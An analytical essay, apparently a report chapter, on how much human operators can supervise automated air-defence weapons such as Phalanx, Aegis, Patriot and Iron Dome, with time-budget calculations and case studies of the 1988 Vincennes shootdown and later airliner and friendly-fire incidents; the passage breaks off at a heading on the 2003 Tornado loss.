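Safeguard was built to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies there, and a mistaken shot would do far less harm than a nuclear warhead that got through. Once a person authorized it, the computer ran most of the battle. Patriot works much lower, where friendly and civilian aircraft fly and the computer is more likely to misidentify a track. Its automatic mode nevertheless kept Safeguard's all-or-nothing approach, which gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

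Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal mode. In early studies, Hawley argued against using it for aircraft because the computer's rules were too brittle, and the first batteries came with guidance not to use it. The Army kept the mode because Safeguard had already supplied the logic and because a war with the Soviet Union might require it. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, puts more weight on the second reason, saying that Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators and that crews can quickly return to human control. So in 1984 the Patriot operator's job was to approve engagements, and automatic mode was for emergencies.

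### The Scud attacks of 1991

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says engineers designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Upgrades from 1988 gave it a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. Iraq's Scuds, which Patriot crews first fought in the Gulf War of 1991, flew at about five times the speed of sound. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict.

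Hawley writes that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described what seemed to be the first successful interception, on 18 January. Two lieutenants and a sergeant monitored the equipment in a control room in Saudi Arabia while the computer issued the command to fire. Witnesses reported that a Scud fell to earth in pieces.

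There was no Scud to intercept, and the first real missile attack on the area came two days later. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* describes the reported interception as a false alarm, and the Department of Defense's *Analysis of CURR Scud Incident List* attributes it to a false target. Nobody in the control room had approved the shot, and the battalion's commander still believed afterwards that it had destroyed a missile.

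Accounts differ on what the Army did next. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* agrees that soldiers at first had no part in the decision to fire, but adds that Patriot units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided. Hawley recalls that the Army came home overconfident, relied on automatic mode, and ignored Hawley's warnings in 1992. Both accounts could be true if some units became wary after firing at false targets while the Army as a whole remembered the apparent successes. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries were again using automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly jets during the invasion.

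In 1984, a Patriot normally needed an operator's approval to fire. After 1991, it often fired at ballistic missiles unless an operator intervened, and the operator had less time to do so than was assumed in the 1984 guidance.

### Defending bases, vehicles and towns

In the summer of 2005 the US Army took a land version of Phalanx to Iraq to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. By 2008 there were more than 30 in the region, and British forces used them around Basra. These guns stood in and around cities, without the open sea that usually surrounds a warship. The Army therefore gave them ammunition that destroys itself in flight, so that live rounds would not fall on people below.

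Official British descriptions of Phalanx are hard to reconcile. According to a defence ministry publication quoted by Bode and Watts, Phalanx can destroy incoming rockets automatically within "very limited parameters". They also quote a minister who told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Both statements are true if "authorise" includes switching the gun to automatic, but then we learn little from the minister's answer about human control over individual shots.

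Vehicle protection systems leave even less room for a supervisor. SIPRI dates the oldest to 1978 and calls the Soviet Drozd the first to become operational, which seems to conflict with Scharre and Horowitz, who date Drozd to 1983. Drozd covered only a 60-degree arc in front of the turret, so the tank's crew had to turn the turret to protect another side. Newer systems cover a wider arc, and the makers of Russia's Afghanit reportedly promise all-round protection.

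SIPRI studied 17 of these systems and found that all were designed to complete the whole engagement alone. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in 1.3 seconds. The crew can shut the system down, but they can't realistically assess individual shots. They can usefully decide only whether to have it on, for example when infantry are walking beside the vehicle. Concern for civilians and friendly troops was one reason the United States had not fielded such a system by 2017.

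Iron Dome, in service since 2011, automated the judgement of whether a rocket is worth intercepting. It predicts where each rocket will land and can let one fall in an empty field. Phalanx also ignores objects that will miss, but it has only one ship to protect, whereas someone has to decide in advance which places Iron Dome should defend. SIPRI says that the choice between semi-automatic and automatic mode depends, as with Patriot, on the type of threat and how close it is.

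### Cheap drones

Russia has sent Iranian-designed Shahed drones against Ukrainian cities since 2022, and by 2025 it sometimes launched hundreds in one night. These drones cost far less than a Patriot missile, which makes guns and other cheap defences attractive.

Drones fly more slowly than missiles, but they can leave a supervisor less time per target if many arrive together. A Shahed flies at roughly 50 metres a second, so it would need more than four minutes to cover the eight miles between Phalanx's first detection and first shot. A missile just below the speed of sound would need 43 seconds. If six drones came together, a supervisor would have 43 seconds for each, falling to about five seconds if fifty came. The real times for drones are probably shorter, since radar tends to detect small drones later.

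Slow targets also weaken one of the simplest safeguards, which is that Phalanx ignores anything below a minimum speed. If a crew lowers that limit to catch drones, the system may also stop ignoring helicopters and light aircraft. The supervisor then has more time for each object but a greater need to identify it. Bode and Watts cite reports that Russia's Pantsir-S1 had trouble with small drones in Libya even before 2021. Thales added its infrared camera to Finland's Crotales partly to help with drones.

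Fast missiles are still a threat. A Phalanx aboard USS *Gravely* destroyed a missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at the ship in the Red Sea, according to Franks, a writer for the defence website Warrior Maven. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that the speed of modern threats left no alternative to artificial intelligence. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), a report by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, found that the number of producers of increasingly autonomous weapons was growing in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe.

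### Was there a steady drift from control to monitoring?

Bode and Watts argue that many small additions have moved operators from active control to passive supervision. Patriot's change in 1991 and the spread of vehicle systems that nobody can supervise shot by shot are good evidence for this.

Phalanx fits the argument less well. It could already run the whole cycle by itself in 1980, so later upgrades could take little control away from the crew, and Block 1B gave them a new decision to make. Aegis could also fire by itself from the beginning, but the Navy was still keeping a person in the loop in 2019. Commanders also sometimes switch automation off. When a Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* in 2006, the ship's captain had apparently turned off some of the automated warning and reaction systems because many Israeli aircraft were nearby, according to the U.S. Naval Institute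 (2006).

It is easier to show that these weapons have spread than that each one has steadily changed. SIPRI says that automatic air defence has worked on the same basic principle since the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War. By 2017, however, industry had built more than 850 Phalanxes for over twenty states, and similar technology protected bases, tanks and towns. More people now monitor such weapons, even if a Phalanx operator's job has changed little since 1980.

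Commanders have accepted automatic fire when a missile was seconds away and held it back when their own aircraft were nearby. These two factors explain the record better than a steady drift toward automation does, but nearly all the evidence comes from American, British and Israeli forces. Russia's S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and react in nine or ten seconds. Its crews would therefore probably need an automatic mode against a large raid, but those figures don't show when Russian commanders allow one. Even less is publicly known about Chinese crews.

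## What can the human supervisor see, decide and stop?

The supervisor of one of these weapons rarely sees the target, because the screen shows only the computer's tracks. This is part of Hawley's definition of supervisory control, in which the operator receives information from a computer, monitors it, and intervenes when necessary. If the computer has labelled a friendly jet as a missile, the screen shows a missile, and the supervisor needs another source of information to find the mistake.

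### Aegis

A computer called Command and Decision governs the Aegis radar and weapons. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes its four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does before a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | tracks the object | works out the firing solution and fires |
| Semi-Auto | works out part of the firing solution | decides to fire |
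| Auto SM | does more of the work | must still act to fire |
| Auto-Special | does everything, including firing | nothing, but can stop it |

Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop. A ship can use several settings at once because each firing rule can apply a different setting to a different threat. The captain might choose Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. According to Montgomery, a rule can specify an object's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass, its identity and its IFF reply. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for technical manuals, states that the purpose of such hand-entered rules is to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

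Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS *Ramage*, described the preparations to Scharre. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's Aegis specialists drafts the rules, and the captain approves them. The crew group the rules into packages, some for normal conditions and some for saturation attacks, and can activate a package with one button. When the ship arrives in its operating area, they disable the weapons and test the rules in the real surroundings to see whether anything there would trigger a rule in peacetime.

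Only the captain may activate the rules. The captain can delegate this power to the tactical action officer on watch, but only in written orders. Galluch was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with no rules active, because a crew can fire quickly by hand at one or two missiles. But a watch has only ten or twelve people, and if they are also fighting patrol boats and launching a helicopter, they can miss a cruise missile coming from another direction.

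The crew can stop a launch with the Fire Inhibit Switch. Unless someone inserts its key and turns it to green, no current can reach the missiles, even if the computer sends a firing command. In a simulator, Scharre watched a crew fire manually in well under a minute. Firing took less than half as long in Semi-Auto and only a few seconds in Auto-Special. Even in Auto-Special, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered otherwise, and turned it back after the shot. In a final run, the crew pressed a button after launch and the simulated missile destroyed itself a few seconds later.

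Scharre concludes that the crew had not handed their decisions to the machine. That is fair for the demonstration, in which turning the key amounted to approving the shot. But the crew faced one target at a time, and the key controls all the ship's weapons, so it can't allow fire at one track while blocking it at another. With twenty tracks on the screen, turning the key to green would release fire at every track that matched an active Auto-Special rule.

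### Phalanx

Phalanx crews have less to look at and fewer settings to choose. Watts and Bode quote Raytheon, the gun's maker, as saying that the Block 1B control stations also help confirm incoming threats on land. Against an anti-ship missile at sea, crews still depend mainly on the radar.

In manual mode an officer gives the order to fire. Crews switch to automatic when they expect too little time to deliberate. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of an operator who turns on the algorithm because too many missiles are approaching. Apart from the speed limits, the crew's main decision before a fight is when to switch. Public descriptions don't identify who makes that decision. On American ships the authority presumably starts with the commanding officer, as it does for Aegis.

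The crew can override the gun, but they can't stop shells it has already fired. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so if a supervisor takes two seconds to notice a mistake and react, the gun will fire about 150 rounds in that time.

### Patriot

Three people operate a Patriot battery's engagement control station, the only part of the battery with a crew. If a track matches the profile of an enemy aircraft or missile, their screens show it as hostile. According to a chart in Hawley's paper, the crew should bring in outside information, judge whether the track is a valid target, and apply the rules of engagement.

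Patriot's operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In either mode, they can abort a missile in flight. Crews can also prevent launches, even in automatic mode, by putting the launchers on standby, as they did for a time in 2003.

Patriot crews had much less say over the rules than Aegis crews. According to *Army of None*, Patriot operators in 2003 could choose among a handful of modes, but other people had written the rules behind those modes years earlier, and the operators might not have fully understood what the designers intended. Aegis rules reflect what the captain wants for a particular deployment. This difference probably matters more than the number of modes, because a supervisor who helped write a rule is more likely to notice when it doesn't fit the situation.

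Patriot and Aegis also place authority differently. For Patriot, an Air Force authority outside the battery grants permission to engage, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several control stations. The people at the consoles may be junior, and Montgomery contrasts their limited experience with the Navy's practice of reserving the decision to engage for a ship's captain. Galluch had served for eighteen years, including on three other Aegis ships, before taking command of *Ramage*.

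### Iron Dome

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control unit and three launchers with twenty interceptors each. According to the US Defense Department's 2020 account, the computer recommends a shot only if people or facilities are in danger. The crew therefore get an assessment of what could happen if they don't fire, which Phalanx and Patriot crews must partly work out themselves. That assessment depends on which places someone has chosen to defend.

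The battery has semi-automatic and automatic modes. Early in its development, an Israeli defence official said better displays would help commanders make hard decisions. Watts and Bode's catalogue doesn't cover how the crew stop an automatic launch, whether they can destroy an interceptor in flight, or what rank the person who approves a shot holds.

An Iron Dome incident in March 2018 gives some evidence of how much time supervisors have. The system fired several salvos at machine-gun fire from Gaza. General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said it had been over-sensitive and had identified a launch towards the community of Zikim. "We had five seconds to decide", he said. His account doesn't settle whether the crew approved the shots or failed to stop them, though the difference may be small when they had so little time.

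A veto can also only stop a mistaken launch of an interceptor. If the computer wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in an empty field, it won't launch an interceptor, and someone has to order it to.

### A time budget for four missiles

Suppose four anti-ship missiles approach a warship five metres above the sea. The ship's radar is 16 metres up. The curve of the earth hides the missiles until they reach the radar horizon, at a distance in kilometres of about

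4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) = 4.12 × (√16 + √5) ≈ 26

with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the way air normally bends radar waves. From there, a missile reaches the ship in about 86 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 29 seconds at 900.

The supervisor can't use all of that time. The budget below rests on these assumptions, which describe no particular ship:

- **Detection.** All four missiles cross the horizon together, and the radar can detect them at once. The crew are already at their consoles.
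- **Tracking.** The radar turns once every four seconds and needs three returns for a valid track. It gets the first return after two seconds on average and the third eight seconds later, so tracking takes ten seconds.
- **Last useful launch.** The ship's interceptors average 600 metres a second and must meet the missiles at least two kilometres away. That flight takes 3.3 seconds, so the last useful launch comes when the slower missiles are three kilometres from the ship, or the faster ones five.
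- **Deciding.** One supervisor judges the missiles one after another, and the launches themselves take no time.

| | 300 metres a second | 900 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Establishing the tracks | −10 | −10 |
| After the last useful launch | −10 | −6 |
| **Left for decisions** | **66** | **13** |
| **For each of four missiles** | **16** | **3** |

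In sixteen seconds, a supervisor might be able to check a track's speed, height and IFF reply and ask a colleague about it, but three seconds is only enough to read a label and press a button. A phased-array radar that established the tracks in two seconds would raise the three seconds to about five. The supervisor could also treat the four faster missiles as one group and spend all 13 seconds on a single decision. This makes sense if they clearly belong to the same attack, but it is risky if one of the tracks is a friendly aircraft.

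These figures leave no time for a second shot. If the crew want time to see whether the first interceptor has hit, which takes three seconds, and then fire another, they have only 14 seconds for each decision against the slower missiles. Against the faster ones, they would have to fire the first interceptor about seven seconds after the missiles crossed the horizon, before the rotating radar had valid tracks.

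A single gun leaves the supervisor even less time. If it opens fire at two miles, as Phalanx does, a missile at 900 metres a second covers the remaining distance in less than four seconds. The gun would have under one second for each of the four missiles. Nobody can approve each burst separately in that time, so any human judgement about the four has to come before the first burst.

Whether the supervisor can abort also depends on distance. An interceptor fired at an aircraft that is 30 kilometres away and approaching at 200 metres a second would fly for more than half a minute at the speed assumed above. The supervisor would have time to notice an error and press the button. In the last useful launch against a sea-skimming missile, the interceptor flies for 3.3 seconds. In Scharre's demonstration, the interceptor took a few seconds just to disappear after the order.

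### How fast the weapons react

Watts and Bode collected published reaction times for many of the 28 air defence systems in their catalogue. Several close-in weapons have reaction times of around six seconds or less.

| Weapon | Reported reaction time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Kashtan-M (Russia) | 3–6 |
| MANTIS (Germany) | 4–5 |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | 4–6 |
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | 5–6 |
| Crotale NG (France) | 6 |
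| Rapier FSC (UK) | 6 |
| Type 730C (China) | under 7 |
| Tor-M1 (Russia) | 5–8 |
| S-400 (Russia) | 9–10 |
| Buk-M2 (Russia) | 10–12 |
| HQ-9 (China) | about 15 |

The catalogue has no figure for Phalanx, Patriot or Aegis, and Iron Dome's maker says only that it reacts quickly. Most of the numbers come from manufacturers, exporters and defence websites, and the catalogue doesn't specify when timing starts or whether it includes a human decision. Rapier, for example, has the same figure as Crotale, even though a British soldier described Rapier as having a man in the loop, with an operator who takes over once the radar has identified an enemy. These numbers are safest read as the time a weapon needs if nobody hesitates.

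A fast reaction matters most when the radar detects a missile late. Suppose rain or clutter hides a missile flying at 900 metres a second until it is ten kilometres away, and a gun should open fire at two miles (3.2 kilometres). The missile takes about seven and a half seconds to get from one point to the other. A weapon that reacts in six seconds can fire in time, but an operator who started to think only after the computer had finished would have about a second and a half to approve the shot.

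### How approval shrinks into a veto

In both modes, the operator can start thinking while the computer is still working. The choice of mode matters if the operator hasn't decided by the last useful moment, because in semi-automatic mode the missile may then hit the ship.

A crew that expects to run out of time therefore has a good reason to switch to automatic before the attack. Montgomery illustrates this with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS *Nitze* in the South China Sea. The captain has required an operator's permission for every engagement, as is usual in peacetime. By the time the alarm sounds, the crew have less than five seconds, and supersonic missiles hit the ship. The story was written to argue for more trust in automation, but the time budget above supports its basic point. Jones and colleagues used similar reasoning in their simulations. They divided the time a threat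 allows among the steps of an engagement, then left the decision to people in a low-stress scenario and fully automated it in a high-stress one.

An operator's approval can also become no more than a veto while the weapon is still officially in semi-automatic mode. An operator with three seconds for each missile can't investigate the computer's recommendation, and is likely to approve it unless something looks obviously wrong. A log would still show that a person approved every shot.

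Crews can also keep human control over firing in an automatic mode. An Aegis crew in Auto-Special with the key at red, or a Patriot crew in automatic with its launchers on standby, has to act before anything can fire. The official mode is therefore an unreliable guide to what the supervisor is doing.

### Control before the attack

Before an attack, people set the weapon's limits, choose its mode and decide when to switch it on. During the attack, a supervisor can approve, refuse or abort particular shots, but has less chance to do so as the time for each shot gets shorter. A supervisor with 16 seconds for each missile may be able to use both kinds of control. If a gun leaves less than a second for each burst, the supervisor can do little more than switch it off before it fires at something else, so almost all the control comes from decisions people made beforehand.

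The quality of that earlier control varies a lot. An Aegis captain can choose rules for the region, test them there and change them, while a Phalanx crew can adjust only a few limits. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American policy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. That claim fits Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 well, but it understates how much an Aegis crew can still change.

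People disagree about how much control in advance should count. Galluch argued that a captain who activates a rule has consciously decided to fire, even if the computer later picks the moment. Bode and Watts put more weight on what operators can do at the point of use, and say that the systems' speed and complexity prevent operators from deliberating. The underlying question is whether a decision about a type of target is also a decision about each object that later fits the description. The answer seems to depend on how well the description separates enemies from everything else nearby. A rule about fast, low, approaching objects may pick out only missiles on an empty sea, but near a friendly airfield it may also pick out friendly aircraft.

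The same problem arises with the British minister's 2014 statement to Parliament that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. In manual mode, a human can authorise a particular shot at a particular object, but in automatic mode authorisation can only mean switching the mode on, which covers every object that meets the gun's criteria while the gun stays in that mode.

Switching on the gun is a serious decision for which a commander can bear responsibility, but whoever makes it doesn't know what the gun will fire at. If a friendly jet flies fast towards the ship an hour later, the gun can fire at it under the same authorisation unless someone switches the gun out of automatic in time.

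## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner in 1988?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards their ship, but the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code.

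People chose the target and ordered the launch, while Aegis supplied the tracks and guided the missiles. The case is therefore a test of human control with automated help, not an example of a weapon firing by itself. The ship's two Phalanx guns were not involved because one was out of order and the crew had set the other to automatic with a hold on firing.

The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the admiral who led the investigation. The investigators had testimony and tapes of Aegis's radar data and many of the crew's button presses. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, held a second inquiry. Iran's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), a written case for the International Court of Justice, says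 that ICAO took much of its material from the American inquiry. The two inquiries are therefore a weak check on each other.

### The seven minutes of the flight

That morning the crew of the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* saw Iranian gunboats approaching a merchant ship. *Vincennes* went to investigate, and one of the boats fired at its helicopter. When two boats turned towards the American ships, the crew of *Vincennes* asked for permission to fire and began shooting at 10:13 local time. The fight was still going on at 10:17, when Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late.

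The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran's air force also used Bandar Abbas airport and had moved at least one F-14 there eight days earlier. American intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. After Iraqi missiles hit USS *Stark* in 1987, commanders had told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

The ranges and heights below come from the Fogarty report, with ranges in nautical miles.

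| Local time | Range | Height in feet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Aegis detects the airliner |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | *Vincennes* sends its first warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | *Vincennes* tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests that the aircraft may be an airliner |
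| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,400 | Another ship sends a warning on the civilian distress frequency; crew members report a descent |
| 10:24:05 | 12 | 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The task force's orders were to mark every track that started in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone had examined it. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this mistake to the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

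About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor reported an IFF reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The ship's intelligence associated the reply's code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s. The airliner had no Mode II equipment. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track, but the IFF set picked up replies only from within a chosen range window, which did not move with the track. The supervisor left the window over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because layers of air were carrying signals unusually far that day.

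Another operator queried the airliner's transponder again and got only a Mode III reply, which civilian and military aircraft both use. The label "F-14" went up on the large display anyway.

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. *Vincennes* first shared the airliner's track with other ships as number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, shared it as 4131. The airliner's number then changed to 4131, and 4474 went to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. At 10:22 someone aboard *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots and 11,900 feet.

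The Fogarty report rules out a mix-up because no two aircraft had the number 4131 at once. But an operator who used the airliner's old number by mistake would still have read another aircraft's details. The crew later gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, which is much closer to the other aircraft's speed than to the airliner's actual 385 knots. The altitude they gave, 7,800 feet, matches neither aircraft, so this explanation remains a guess.

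### Why the warnings failed

UPI (1988) reported that ICAO counted seven warnings on a military distress frequency, which the airliner had no equipment to receive. *Vincennes* also sent warnings on the civilian distress frequency, but addressed them to an "unknown aircraft" or "unidentified aircraft" at a stated course and speed, so a pilot who heard one might not have realised whom it was for. The investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening.

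Only one warning, from *Sides*, included the airliner's own transponder code. The Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says* gives ICAO's estimate that the pilot had about 40 seconds to react to it. The range in the Fogarty report implies a little over a minute. *Vincennes* could not listen to the pilot's routine conversation with air traffic controllers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, so the crew missed the simplest evidence that the flight was civilian.

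### The order to fire

Captain Will Rogers had told the task force commander that *Vincennes* would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. At 20 miles Rogers waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Just over a minute later, crew members began to report that it was descending. Within about 20 to 30 seconds of the first report, Rogers decided to fire. By then the aircraft was within the 13-mile range of a missile that Iranian fighters might carry, and the ship's missiles would become less effective inside ten miles.

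Even launching the missiles took a lot of human work. The officer coordinating air defence kept getting the message "SELECT WEAPON" when pressing buttons, because a step was missing. The first missile left 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key.

### A climbing aircraft and a descending one

| | What Aegis recorded | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
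| Height | climbing, 12,950 feet at launch | descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |

Data and testimony from *Sides* agree with the Aegis data that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. It is much harder to establish what the crew of *Vincennes* said about its altitude before the launch. The internal circuit they used for these reports is not on the investigators' list of recorded circuits, so the evidence comes mostly from people's memories.

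Some of those memories were wrong. One supervisor recalled 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, but that was the airliner's height about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. This error can't explain the reports made before the launch. The tactical information coordinator, who made most of them, may have read out ranges that others took for heights, or confused the two numbers on the screen. Either mistake would explain why the reported height kept falling, because the range was falling.

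The investigators' other explanation was stress. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised them that the coordinator seemed to have unconsciously changed the information to fit an expected attack, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". Conditions in the control room make this believable, as the guns were firing and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment off the desks. The coordinator also used every pause on the circuit to remind people about the aircraft, fearing that the gunboats were distracting them.

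But the theory is hard to test, because it would fit almost any error that matched the crew's expectations. The closest comparison is *Sides*, whose crew had also heard *Vincennes* call the aircraft an F-14. One of them judged it a civilian flight, and an officer decided it was no threat. However, *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it, so stress was only one of several differences between the ships.

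### The displays and the captain

The large screens in front of Rogers showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show its height in real time. Someone had to read the height on a smaller console display, then read it again to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had such a display directly ahead but did not check it before passing on reports that the airliner was descending. The airliner gained about 300 feet every ten seconds in the last minute before launch, so two readings would have shown that the reports were wrong.

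Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. The investigators also asked for an IFF window that would follow the selected track. They still concluded, correctly, that Aegis had "functioned as designed", but the design made vital information too easy to miss.

Rogers had also rearranged the control room in a way that weakened its checks. The adviser had to watch the air picture while sending radio reports about both the air and surface fights. An officer who had not finished qualifying for the usual air defence coordinator's job took it over. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that this removed a second check on what the captain heard, though he thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen that.

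A more serious criticism concerns the gunboats. *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, and Iran argued in its court case that this was unlawful. The American rules of engagement allowed pursuit into those waters only while the boats remained an imminent threat. Rogers said that the boats were still closing and that he would have broken off if they had left. Lawful or not, the fight took up most of his attention, so he relied mainly on what the adviser told him about the aircraft. In Rogers's favour, he had permission to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held fire.

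Iran went further and argued that the American ships had not misidentified the airliner. The recordings are strong evidence against this. *Vincennes* was reporting an F-14 to its commander by radio more than three minutes before the launch, so the report could not have been invented afterwards to excuse the shootdown.

Senior officers disagreed about which mistake mattered most. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted that either this report or the F-14 label had been decisive, since without them the ship would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying straight at it. The timing fits both views, because the descent reports came just as the aircraft reached the range at which Rogers felt he could wait no longer.

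Crowe had an interest in the outcome. In his first public account, he said the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted each of these claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. Crowe later endorsed the finding that nobody aboard the Vincennes was culpable and held Iran mainly responsible. The Pentagon cleared Rogers and the crew, and a covering memorandum in the Department of Defense file directed that the one administrative censure be withdrawn. Iran and the United States settled the court case in February 1996.

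### Would more automation have prevented it?

One lesson from *Vincennes* is that the ship needed more automation, because the crew misjudged the situation even though the computer's data were correct. This fits Montgomery's wider argument that American policy puts too much faith in human judgement over machine performance. The investigators also supported it, writing that Rogers might not have fired if his only tactical information had come from Aegis.

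But Aegis would have needed more than accurate data to decide for itself whether to fire. It could not identify types of aircraft, and somebody would have had to give it a firing rule. A rule to fire at any "assumed enemy" that flew straight at the ship and came within 12 miles would have made Aegis shoot down Flight 655, even if nobody had mistakenly believed the plane was descending. If the rule had also required a military IFF code or a real descent, Aegis would not have fired.

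The outcome would therefore have depended on the people who wrote the rule. The task force's order to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, which Crist later had corrected, suggests that the rule might have been a bad one. The record supports automation that checks people's reports, such as a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing or an IFF set that follows the right aircraft, more than it supports automation that fires.

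The rival lesson is that automation helped cause the error. Bode and Watts, who examine Flight 655 as one of four cases of people working with air defence systems, argue that automation has left operators with minimal but impossibly complex roles. Some of the evidence from Flight 655 supports this. The crew had to piece together information from several displays, and the big screen showed a label entered by a person beside accurate radar data. The task force commander had no usable real-time data link with which to check the report, and he approved the engagement partly because he trusted Aegis, so the system's reputation made a human mistake more credible.

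The idea of a passive operator fits less well, because the crew challenged the aircraft by radio, labelled it an F-14 themselves and acted on reports that contradicted the computer's correct data. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The crew had little time because the airport was only 47 miles away, not because of Aegis, whose long-range radar detected the airliner almost as soon as it took off. Automation probably contributed through poor displays and misplaced confidence, but people made the decision to fire.

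### Malaysia Airlines 17 and Ukraine International 752

There is much less evidence about what the crews knew in two later shootdowns. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. Dutch-led investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. There is no public record of the crew's screens comparable to the Aegis tapes, so outsiders can't tell what identification the crew had, whether the machine misled them, whether anyone else was giving them information, or why they fired.

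Ukraine International Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran's air defences went on high alert. Two missiles from a Tor-M1 battery hit it and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran's first official report blamed a misaligned battery, failed communication between the troops and their commanders, and a decision to fire without authorisation, according to OPSGROUP, an aviation information service. If that is right, a person again decided to fire, but with worse information than the crew of *Vincennes* had. A misaligned radar can show an aircraft in the wrong direction, so rereading the screen would not have corrected the error. This account comes from Iran's government, whose forces fired the missiles and which denied responsibility for days.

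## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar. The Patriot computers showed missiles where there were none, and the crews accepted what they saw, whereas the crew of USS *Vincennes* had misjudged correct data from Aegis.

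Patriot crews in this war were supposed to stop short-range ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The United States and four other countries deployed about 60 batteries, and coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties around them in 30 days.

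### The Tornado

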